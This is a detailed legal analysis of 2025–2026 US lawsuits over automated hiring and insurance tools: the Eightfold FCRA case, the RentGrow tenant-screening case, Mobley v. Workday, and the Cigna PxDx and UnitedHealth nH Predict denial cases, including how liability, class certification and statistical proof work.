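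But Fannie Mae ran the program for another purpose, to let lenders find out whether it would buy their loans. Eightfold doesn't hire the people it scores, and it is harder to name a purpose for the Match Score other than informing employers about applicants.

The National Law Review raises another possible defence, the FCRA's exemption for a report that covers only its author's own "transactions or experiences" with the consumer, such as a former employer's account of someone's work. Eightfold could hardly use this exemption if its score draws on outside profiles, and it gains little experience of an applicant from a form she fills in on its website.

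Eightfold moved the case from state to federal court, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on its motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026. She had not yet ruled when Epstein Becker Green, the law firm that published *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), reviewed the case about a month later. If she denies the motion, the applicants will still have to prove what data the software used.

A company that wilfully violates the FCRA owes each affected person between $100 and $1,000, without proof of any loss, so a class of one million applicants could claim from $100 million to $1 billion. California's equivalent law sets a minimum award of $10,000, but that minimum is not available in class actions. *Safeco* also held that a company doesn't act wilfully if its reading of the FCRA was mistaken but reasonable. The complaint cites the 2024 circular as evidence that Eightfold knew its reading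 was wrong. But every application that the complaint dates to a particular month came after the Bureau had withdrawn the circular, and no appeals court had settled how the law applies to such scores. Eightfold could therefore lose on the definition and still owe very little under federal law.

### What a victory would give applicants

Unlike the discrimination claims against the hiring vendor Workday, this lawsuit doesn't depend on showing that the software is biased. That makes it easier to prove and limits what it can achieve. An applicant would see her report, including the score, and could correct mistaken facts. She would not learn how the software had weighed those facts, and the employer would not have to give her a reason. (Colorado will require some notice of automated decisions from January 2027.)

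The final notice would also have to state that Eightfold did not make the decision. Bhaumik's complaint suggests why that could sound strange. If a low rank means that no recruiter opens the application, nobody at the employer made the decision either. The complaint tries to address this by treating the low ranking itself as an adverse action, so that applicants would get their reports before the ranking took effect. That would be the right point for the safeguard, but an employer with 1,000 applicants might have to write to most of them before interviewing anyone.

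### RentGrow and indirect suppliers

A tenant-screening case in Washington, D.C., shows that a vendor can also be liable under a more general law. RentGrow sells landlords reports on prospective tenants. The National Association of Consumer Advocates, a nonprofit, sued it in 2024 for supplying inaccurate and biased reports while misrepresenting their quality. RentGrow (2025) answered, much as Eightfold has, that it provided "purely business-to-business services" and had none of the dealings with consumers that the law covers.

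Judge Leslie Meek rejected this in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant RentGrow, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The District's consumer protection law covers anyone who supplies goods or services "either directly or indirectly", and a report that helps a landlord choose a tenant is part of a property transaction. The nonprofit could sue on behalf of the general public without naming a tenant who had lost a home. The judge decided only that the case could continue, and RentGrow (2025) denied liability the following month. According to EPIC's *Judge Says DC Consumer Protection Law May Hold Tenant Screening Company Liable* (2025), RentGrow's parent company, Yardi, is no longer a defendant, for jurisdictional reasons.

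Eightfold says the FCRA does not apply to it, while RentGrow argued that the FCRA overrode the local law. RentGrow pointed to negligence claims and deadlines for handling disputes, but Meek disagreed because the nonprofit had not sued for negligence and the local law does not set such deadlines. Other vendors will probably make the same argument. A notice in the Federal Register (2025), published a few weeks before her order, describes a "strong preemption provision" that Congress added in 1996 to avoid a patchwork of conflicting state rules.

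The order does not settle Eightfold's case, since the FCRA has no phrase like "directly or indirectly". But selling only to businesses is no defence under the FCRA either. Credit bureaus sell most of their reports to businesses, and the FCRA defines a consumer reporting agency as one that supplies reports to third parties. Eightfold needs to make the narrower case that the employer is evaluating its own applicants, using a tool that Eightfold merely sold it.

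## The Workday hiring lawsuit

A hiring vendor may also be held responsible for discrimination itself, a more serious charge than the missing notices in *Kistler v. Eightfold*. In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software runs the job application pages of thousands of employers. Mobley is Black, over 40, and has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday since 2017 and that every employer turned him down. One of the jobs, at Hewlett Packard, required much the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing there.

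Workday is the only defendant, although the employers did the hiring. A lawyer quoted by HR Brew called it "somewhat of a unique case" and compared suing only Workday to going for the head of the snake.

### From job posting to rejection

The employer starts the decision chain by writing the job posting and choosing which of Workday's AI features to switch on. The lawsuit now concerns three of them. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the posting and the application, then grades the overlap as strong, good, fair or low. Spotlight measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants who might suit a new vacancy. Spotlight and Fetch belong to HiredScore, which Workday acquired in 2024. The employer's recruiters then use or ignore the results.

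The two sides disagree about how much the recruiter decides. Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools "do not make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control. Mobley says that in many cases an applicant can advance only by getting past the screening software.

Both descriptions could be accurate. Suppose 200 people apply for a job and the recruiter reads only the 25 applications that the software ranks as the best matches. When she fills the job, the other 175 applicants get a rejection email, though nobody has read their applications. The recruiter made every hiring decision, but the ranking determined which applicants she considered.

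Mobley applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 one morning and received a rejection at 1:50. A recruiter probably didn't read his application in that time, but the AI may not have rejected him either. Employers can set "knockout questions", such as whether the applicant has a particular licence, and the software then applies the employer's rule by rejecting anyone who gives the wrong answer.

### Why Workday might be an agent

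Federal laws against discrimination based on race, sex, age or disability apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California agreed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that Workday was not an employment agency. An agency finds workers for employers or jobs for workers. Mobley found the jobs himself, on sites such as LinkedIn, and Workday only screened him after he had applied.

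But the same laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In ordinary law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. The principal is usually liable for what the agent does. Workday argued that the word "agent" only made employers liable for their agents' actions. Lin held that an agent can be liable too, if the employer has delegated to it a task that employers traditionally perform. Rejecting applicants is such a task, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated it to Workday.

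Lin relied partly on a 1982 appeals court decision about a company that ran a retirement plan for an employer. The company calculated benefits from mortality tables that led to higher payments for men, and the court held it liable as the employer's agent. Lin wrote that under Workday's argument, the company could have escaped liability by selling the employer software that did the same calculations.

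This does not make every software company an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the decision. A knockout question is similar, since the employer chooses both the question and the acceptable answer. Workday's tools, however, allegedly recommended some applicants and rejected others on grounds the employer had not specified.

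Lin worried about what would happen if vendors were exempt. At the hearing, she asked about a vendor that deliberately builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically black colleges, without telling the employers who buy it. (Mobley attended one, Morehouse College.) Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If vendors were exempt, nobody would be liable, because the law would not cover the vendor and the employers would not have intended to discriminate. The European court in *SCHUFA* also extended the law to a vendor to prevent a gap.

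The example is less persuasive for Mobley's remaining claims. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged, at most, that Workday knew its tools had unequal effects. His remaining claims allege disparate impact, which doesn't require intent, so he could bring them against an employer that didn't know how the tool worked. The practical obstacle is that an employer with 60 applicants for a job may have too few to reveal a pattern, while a tool that hundreds of employers share could produce one that only its vendor is in a position to see.

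An agent normally acts under the principal's control, yet Lin thought Workday needed to be liable in its own right partly because its customers did not tightly control it. The two ideas are compatible if control means setting the task, as a client does for a lawyer, without supervising each step. Workday could still argue that customers configure its tools so much that the tools resemble a spreadsheet, or that customers control so little that Workday is not their agent. None of this is settled, because Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true.

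### From one applicant to 15,000

The age claim is a *collective action*, which people must opt in to join. Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) allowed Mobley to invite anyone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". An applicant qualifies if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and Workday either passed that result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

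Workday objected that the group had no members because the company never recommends anyone. Lin answered that a "low" grade from Candidate Skills Match could count as a denied recommendation, and told the two sides to work out which grades would count. Workday also said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Lin did not think that widespread discrimination, if it had happened, was a reason not to notify people of the case.

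The judge defined the injury as losing the chance to compete on equal terms. This avoids the problem of proving but-for causation, since a recruiter might have rejected a particular applicant whatever the software did. Applicants who want the court to make Workday change its tools need not show that they would have got the job, though their qualifications could matter if they seek damages.

Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday's Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025) reported that in July 2025 Lin refused to exclude people screened by HiredScore's tools. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join the lawsuit, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb (2026), and more than 15,000 did.

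The day before that deadline, Lin ruled on whether job applicants could bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. The law forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in ways that deprive "any individual" of opportunities. The words "his employees" can be read to limit the rule to people who already work for the employer, and two federal appeals courts outside California have held that applicants cannot bring these claims. Workday pointed out that Congress had tried and failed to add applicants to the rule, and that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Lin rejected both arguments, Epstein Becker Green reports.

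She later refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* The age claims could therefore go through a trial and still fail on appeal, regardless of the evidence about the software. The race and sex claims don't face this risk, because the statute behind them expressly mentions applicants.

### Bias tests and California law

On 28 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that attorney-client privilege may protect bias-testing data that Workday prepared at its lawyers' direction, but that the plaintiffs can obtain the underlying facts about how the tools performed. The plaintiffs may therefore have to repeat the analysis at their own expense.

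Privilege gives companies a reason to run their bias tests through lawyers, and without it some might not test at all. But it can also limit a company's defence, because a party generally cannot rely on privileged material in court while hiding it from the other side. Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, but it may have to choose between using those tests in its defence and keeping them secret.

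In June Lin let a claim under California's discrimination law proceed, even for people outside California who had applied for jobs elsewhere. In 2024 she had dismissed an earlier version, which accused Workday of helping employers to discriminate, because Mobley had not named an employer that had done so. The plaintiffs now alleged that Workday itself had discriminated, as the employers' agent, using tools that it designed and ran from its California headquarters.

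Workday argued that it could not be liable under California law if its customer was not. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, from the law firm Duane Morris, Lin disagreed because an agent can be directly liable for its own conduct. This matters because California law may reach a vendor even when it does not reach the employer using the vendor's software, such as one in Ohio.

Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that she also let a claim proceed that the software penalises signs of illness, such as gaps in employment history. Workday had challenged only whether the plaintiffs were allowed to add this theory, so the ruling does not establish that the theory is sound.

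### Whether one tool makes one case

On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs also asked Lin to certify a class action, which, unlike a collective action, can include people who have not signed up. According to a Reuters report that Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) relays in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, the plaintiffs say Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing workforces. If an employer's staff are mostly young and white, software that looks for similar people could reproduce that pattern even without a field for age or race. Workday disputes this account and says its tools look only at qualifications.

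In their earlier motion on the age claim, the plaintiffs argued that Workday's screening products were a single policy that every member of the group had faced. Four other applicants supported Mobley with sworn statements. Each had sent hundreds of applications and received at least one automated rejection for a job whose requirements they met.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings Workday made in reply on 10 November. In the first, Workday opposes the class action and calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. Workday argues that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so a court could judge only job by job whether Workday had acted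 as an agent.

In the second filing, Workday asks Lin to break up the age collective. Members would then have to sue individually, and few could afford to do that over a job they may not have got anyway.

Much depends on a distinction the US Supreme Court drew in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011). The court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart together over pay and promotions, because local managers had discretion over those decisions. But it said that a biased test used on every applicant could support a class action. The plaintiffs argue that Workday's software is such a test, while Workday describes thousands of managers making separate decisions.

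Each side is partly right. Candidate Skills Match is one piece of software, and an expert can determine whether it gives older people lower grades without interviewing any recruiter. But how much a grade mattered depends on the employer. Lin could decide first whether the tool is biased and leave individual losses for later, as she suggested in 2025. That would be harder if customers' settings change the grades themselves, or if the three features have little in common.

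Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### Proving bias with a shared tool

To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify a specific practice, and show that the practice caused the disparity. In 2024 Lin inferred a possible disparity from Mobley's record. She compared it to a hundred qualified applicants like him all failing to get a job with one employer.

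That was enough to start a lawsuit, but it is weak proof. Columbus' BIN 1230 cites a Workday witness's figures of more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers through Workday in 2024, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. At that rate, an applicant would have roughly a 1 in 2,700 chance of 100 failures in a row. If the odds of an offer were 2%, perhaps because the jobs were popular, the chance would be 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 13%. Many people with no complaint against the software would have a record like Mobley's.

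Workday's preferred comparison has the same weakness. Workday says that 112 of the employers in the plaintiffs' sworn statements had enabled one of the challenged features and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants reported rejection or silence from both groups. But most applications end that way with or without AI. The comparison shows that a rejection through Workday's website doesn't mean that its AI was involved. It can't show that the AI is fair, which would require the rates at which older and younger people succeeded.

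Suppose 112 employers used the feature, 500 did not, and all had the same number and mix of applicants. The interview rates below are invented.

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | Older rate as a share of younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature on (112 employers) | 10% | 6% | 60% |
| Feature off (500 employers) | 10% | 9% | 90% |
| All employers together | 10% | 8.5% | 85% |

Federal guidelines on race and sex use a rule of thumb that a ratio below 80% suggests a problem. The combined figures give a ratio of 85%, so someone who saw only those might conclude that nothing was wrong. Separating the employers that used the feature from those that left it off shows its effect. The second group also provides a baseline, because older applicants do slightly worse there too, and Workday is not responsible for that part of the difference. Real employers that buy the feature may differ from those that don't,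 so an expert would also have to allow for the kinds of jobs they offer.

### Who has the records

The calculation requires knowing who was scored, how old they were and what happened to them. No single party has all of this.

| What the court needs to know | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|
| Whether the employer had switched the feature on | Workday |
| The applicant's grade | Workday stores it, but its contracts restrict access |
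| The applicant's age | The applicant; otherwise, clues such as a graduation year |
| Whether a recruiter saw the grade or filtered by it | The employer, if it kept a log |
| Why the employer rejected the applicant | The employer, if someone wrote down a reason |

Workday now says that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 "there is no evidence" that its AI scored them. Workday is poorly placed to fault applicants for lacking that evidence, because it stores the grades and they see only a web page and a rejection email. In 2025 Workday told Lin that it could look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match grade if the customer agreed, and its contracts make an exception for court orders.

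The plaintiffs' lawyers may share the blame for the missing evidence. *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that in January 2026 they had to answer Judge Lin's complaint that they had unreasonably delayed the case. Workday says that the data they obtained includes no ages, so their expert did not analyse age, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. The 15,000 can state their own ages, but the proof depends on comparing them with younger applicants, who are not part of the case. Lin had suggested estimating ages from graduation years or work history, as another court did in a case against Google.

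Missing records could hurt Workday as well. Without applicants' ages, it cannot use real applications to show that its tools treat older people equally. If the plaintiffs prove a disparity, age discrimination law would require Workday to prove that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. How well an applicant's skills match the job seems like such a factor, but Workday would need records of what the software compared. An employer would likewise need a log to show that its recruiter had overruled the software.

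Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, suggest checking for this problem before an employer adopts a tool. They studied a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering, and modelled what information existed at each step and who could see it. They point out that an explanation of the algorithm alone can't answer "Why was the candidate rejected?", because that question is about the whole process. If neither the vendor nor the employer keeps a record that links the grade to the rejection, no later explanation will be reliable.

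### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported Mobley early in the case (Bloomberg Law, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). But in April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact.

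The order does not stop Mobley's lawsuit. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination statute in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it under the age discrimination law in 2005. A president cannot repeal either law by executive order. Applicants must still complain to the EEOC before they sue, but they don't need the agency to agree with them.

The loss is greater for people who have not sued yet. Claims Journal cites experts who think there have been few such lawsuits partly because applicants often don't know that an employer used AI. The EEOC can investigate before any applicant becomes suspicious, and it can demand records from employers and vendors. A private plaintiff has to put together a plausible complaint before trying to get those records, so Mobley relied on a list of rejections and the time of an email.

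Some states have moved the other way. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. Connecticut employers can't, since October 2026, defend against a discrimination claim by saying that they used an automated tool. Texas also has a new AI law, but it requires proof of intent to discriminate. If Lin's June ruling survives an appeal, an applicant in Texas might be able to avoid that requirement by suing under California law, as long as the vendor runs its software from California.

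## Health insurance denials signed by doctors

In the hiring cases, the vendor and the employer are separate companies, and each can say that the other decided. A health insurer often owns the software and employs the doctor who signs the denial, so it has no outside vendor to blame. Patients suing Cigna and UnitedHealth instead dispute whether the doctor decided anything. Both companies say that clinicians make the decisions.

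American insurers generally pay only for care that is *medically necessary*, meaning suitable and needed for the patient's condition. In many states, a doctor must review a claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds.

### Cigna's batches

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which Cigna will cover each one. When a bill arrives after treatment, software checks its procedure and diagnosis codes against the list. Cigna pays if they match; otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

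In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published figures from Cigna's internal records. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to refuse more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000. Former employees said medical directors signed the refusals in batches without opening a patient's file, and one former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took about 10 seconds.

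Refusing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At five minutes each, it would take 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for the same two months.

Cigna had a financial reason to avoid that. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created the list, said it had been cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. Former executives said an ordinary refusal cost up to a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated this would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. An ordinary review could easily have cost more than that, so on these figures PxDx made the refusals worthwhile because the doctors spent almost no time on them. Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

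Nick van Terheyden, a physician, was one patient who did appeal. His doctor had ordered a $350 vitamin D test because of persistent bone pain. The test found a deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although the test was the way to document one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test had been necessary.

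Cigna told ProPublica that the outlet's reporting was "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests, and that the review doesn't prevent anyone from getting care because it happens after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in the lawsuit, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no figure of its own. It said its medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services are medically necessary.

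A mismatch between two codes doesn't establish that a test was unnecessary for a particular patient. A computer can detect the mismatch, and a doctor who checks the comparison adds little. Van Terheyden's case depended on information in the medical record, and a medical director who sees only the codes reviews such a case in name only, however qualified she is.

### UnitedHealth's length-of-stay estimates

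nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, is used while care is still under way. Older patients often leave hospital for rehabilitation in a nursing home, and the insurer has to decide how long to keep paying for it. The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care she should need, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*.

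The plaintiffs belonged to UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

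The plaintiffs say managers pressured staff to follow the estimates. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by the health news site STAT that cited internal documents setting a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the projected number of days. The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that the complaint alleges UnitedHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the model.

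For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the goal to each patient, staff had almost no discretion. If they applied it to an average over many patients, staff could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's.

UnitedHealthcare says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). Its lawyer denied at a hearing that AI is used "in place of individual decisions by clinicians" (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Motions Hearing*, 2024).

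That denial doesn't resolve the complaint, because a company can leave the formal decision to a clinician and still judge her work by how closely it follows a forecast. The underwriter in the loan example had too little time and information, whereas the plaintiffs say UnitedHealth's reviewers had the patient's file but were not free to act on it.

### What reversals on appeal can prove

The complaint also alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, but that figure covers only the denials that patients appealed. Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, explains that patients won 90% of these appeals and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

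At those rates, patients appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18 of those appeals. Nobody has re-examined the other 9,980 denials, so the insurer's error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% (18 mistakes), if all of those were correct, to 99.98% (9,998 mistakes), if all were wrong. The true rate depends on who appeals, as two invented cases show.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 2,000 | 9,000 |
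| Share of these that patients appeal | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Successful appeals | 18 | 18 |
| Correct denials | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of these that patients appeal | 0.025% | 0.2% |
| Unsuccessful appeals | 2 | 2 |
| Reversal rate | 90% | 90% |
| Error rate of all denials | 20% | 90% |

The reversal rate equals the error rate only if patients appeal wrongful and correct denials equally often. People with a strong case have more reason to appeal, which would put the true error rate below 90%. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal, or have no family to do it for them, which would push the true error rate up.

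A reversal may also rest on medical records that the first reviewer never received. It shows a problem with the denial but not necessarily with the forecast, since a clinician may have ended the care for some other reason. These caveats do little to help UnitedHealth, because when hardly anyone appeals, a small number of reversals is not evidence that the remaining denials were right.

Figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers give a more useful minimum. According to Potter, they denied 3.2 million requests in 2023 for *prior authorisation*, the insurer's approval of a treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Appeals therefore overturned at least

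3.2 million × 0.12 × 0.80 ≈ 307,000

denials, or nearly 10% of the total. The error rate among the other 88% is still unknown. The 12% appeal rate is also 60 times the rate in the complaint, which suggests that the 0.2% figure may not describe Medicare Advantage patients well.

Independent clinicians could estimate the error rate by reviewing a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. With 400 files, the estimate would usually fall within five percentage points of the true figure. The reviewers would need to see what information the insurer had at the time to distinguish bad decisions from denials caused by missing paperwork.

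### Why a promise of a doctor's review survives

Federal law blocks many lawsuits over denied care through *pre-emption*, the rule that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The Medicare Act displaces most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), which governs benefits from private employers, displaces state laws that "relate to" those benefits. ERISA's own remedies are mostly limited to the unpaid benefit and court orders such as injunctions, and they do not include punitive damages.

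In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the state-law claims in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, including those for insurance bad faith and unfair insurance practices. He let the claims for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith proceed, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*. The Star Tribune reports that the plan documents had described "clinical services staff" and "physicians" as making coverage decisions.

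A court can decide whether UnitedHealth kept that promise without deciding whether Medicare should have covered Lokken's twentieth day of rehabilitation. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) calls this "decoupling" the denial of benefits from the allegation about AI. Tunheim also excused the plaintiffs from completing Medicare's appeals process before they sued.

This route is narrow. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that federal law barred a state-law case about how UnitedHealthcare had marketed its Medicare Advantage plans (Hilton, 2026, *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors*). The Minnesota court does not have to follow the Ninth Circuit, but the case shows that a claim about misleading statements may fail where a contract claim survives.

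The Cigna patients had insurance through employers, and ERISA lets them enforce the terms of their plans. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the tests. But they also alleged that Cigna had promised in its policies that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Cigna replied that its doctors did so, using PxDx.

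Drozd found that Cigna's reading, which would let an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button", conflicted with the plain language of the plan. He therefore allowed a claim to proceed for breach of *fiduciary duty*, the duty to run the plan in its members' interests.

Drozd also allowed a claim under a California law that lets only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional refuse care as medically unnecessary. ERISA would normally override a state rule about processing claims, but it makes an exception for laws that regulate insurance. He held that the exception applied because the rule changes what insurers can sell. Californians can't choose a cheaper policy under which software decides what is medically necessary.

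He added that requiring a review makes insurers more likely to pay claims. Cigna's estimate for the nerve test supports this. If every refusal needed an ordinary review, paying the $135 would often be cheaper.

These legal claims have two weaknesses. An insurer can withdraw the promise they rely on by rewriting its plan documents to say that software will help decide. A patient who wants money must also show that the missing review caused her a loss. If a careful doctor would have refused the same insurance claim, the lack of a review was not a but-for cause of the denial. The Cigna plaintiffs can partly avoid this problem because they want the court to order Cigna to change its process, which would protect later patients but would not pay anyone's old bill.

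### The lawsuits in late 2026

Suzanne Kisting-Leung, the first-named plaintiff against Cigna, and two of the other five plaintiffs can no longer pursue the claims about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that the company sends a distinctive letter after every PxDx refusal and had sent none to these three, who had no evidence to the contrary. As in the Workday case, the company's own records determined whose claim the software had handled.

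Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, lost his California claim because he filed it too late. According to his complaint, a 2016 denial letter mentioned PxDx, but he says he learned what Cigna was doing only from the ProPublica article seven years later. His fiduciary claim survived because its deadline depends on what he actually knew.

The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) reports that by August 2026 two plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The two sides proposed that the plaintiffs file their request for a class action by 29 October, with the last written arguments in March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut, and the lawyers are sharing witnesses and documents.

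In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to disclose internal records about nH Predict, including records on whether its designers meant it to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The plaintiffs' narrow claim helped them get these records. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that the court allowed the disclosure because the case depends on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise about clinicians.

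UnitedHealth then asked to add a defence based on the *filed-rate doctrine*, which bars courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The defence could matter if the plaintiffs ask for part of their premiums back, arguing that they paid for a clinician's judgement and didn't get it. The plaintiffs objected in their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier. The court allowed the change on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026).

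The plaintiffs have yet to prove that either company broke its promise.

### Rules that require a clinician to decide

The California law in the Cigna case states who must make the decision. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, also requires the clinician who decides to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software may not itself deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, or base its output solely on data about groups of patients. SB 1120 covers "other software tools" as well as AI and algorithms, so Cigna would gain little by arguing that PxDx is not an algorithm.

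Federal law prevents SB 1120 from governing Medicare Advantage plans such as Lokken's. SB 1120 also doesn't apply to plans in which the employer pays workers' medical claims itself and hires an insurer only to administer the plan, because ERISA exempts those plans from state insurance law. Most Americans with job-based insurance are in such plans.

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. A doctor or another health professional with relevant expertise must review a denial before the insurer issues it. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, issued guidance that allows insurers to use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. But an insurer may not end the care based on that prediction alone, and must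 first reassess the patient's condition. The tool described in the guidance closely resembles nH Predict, but the guidance was issued too late to help Lokken.

In January 2026 CMS began testing AI in prior authorisation for traditional Medicare, where the government pays for care directly. Traditional Medicare had used prior authorisation sparingly. It conducted fewer than 400,000 reviews in 2023, according to Potter, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), runs in six states and covers selected services, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. Technology companies screen the requests with AI and other tools, but only a licensed clinician may refuse one.

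CMS pays these companies a share of the money their refusals save, though it also adjusts the payments for the quality of their work and can audit their decisions. The clinician who must approve a refusal still works for a company that earns more when she approves it, which is a reason to doubt that requiring her approval is a sufficient safeguard.

### Whether a signature is enough

A signature proves that a clinician approved the result, but whether it satisfies the law depends on what the law requires her to do before signing. Under the older California law, Cigna can argue that a doctor who glances at two codes and a coverage policy has made the decision. Drozd rejected that argument on the facts the patients alleged, including the 1.2 seconds. The law sets no minimum amount of review, so if the evidence shows that doctors spent longer, he will have to decide how much is enough.

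SB 1120 requires doctors to consider a patient's history before denying a claim, which makes it harder for Cigna to rely on sign-offs from doctors who never see that history. But the law doesn't define an adequate review in detail, as Colorado's AI law tries to do.

The time a doctor spends on a claim is a poor test of the review, because a specialist can recognise some errors at a glance and a slow reviewer may still defer to the machine, as experiments have found. Better measures would be how often Cigna's doctors opened a file and how often they approved a claim that PxDx had marked for refusal. If they almost never did either, their sign-off made almost no difference to the outcome.

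Unlike Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver who became a moral crumple zone in the Uber case, the doctors have not taken the blame so far. The named defendants in both insurance cases are companies, and they cite their clinicians' involvement as a defence, so the doctors' signatures may still protect their employers.

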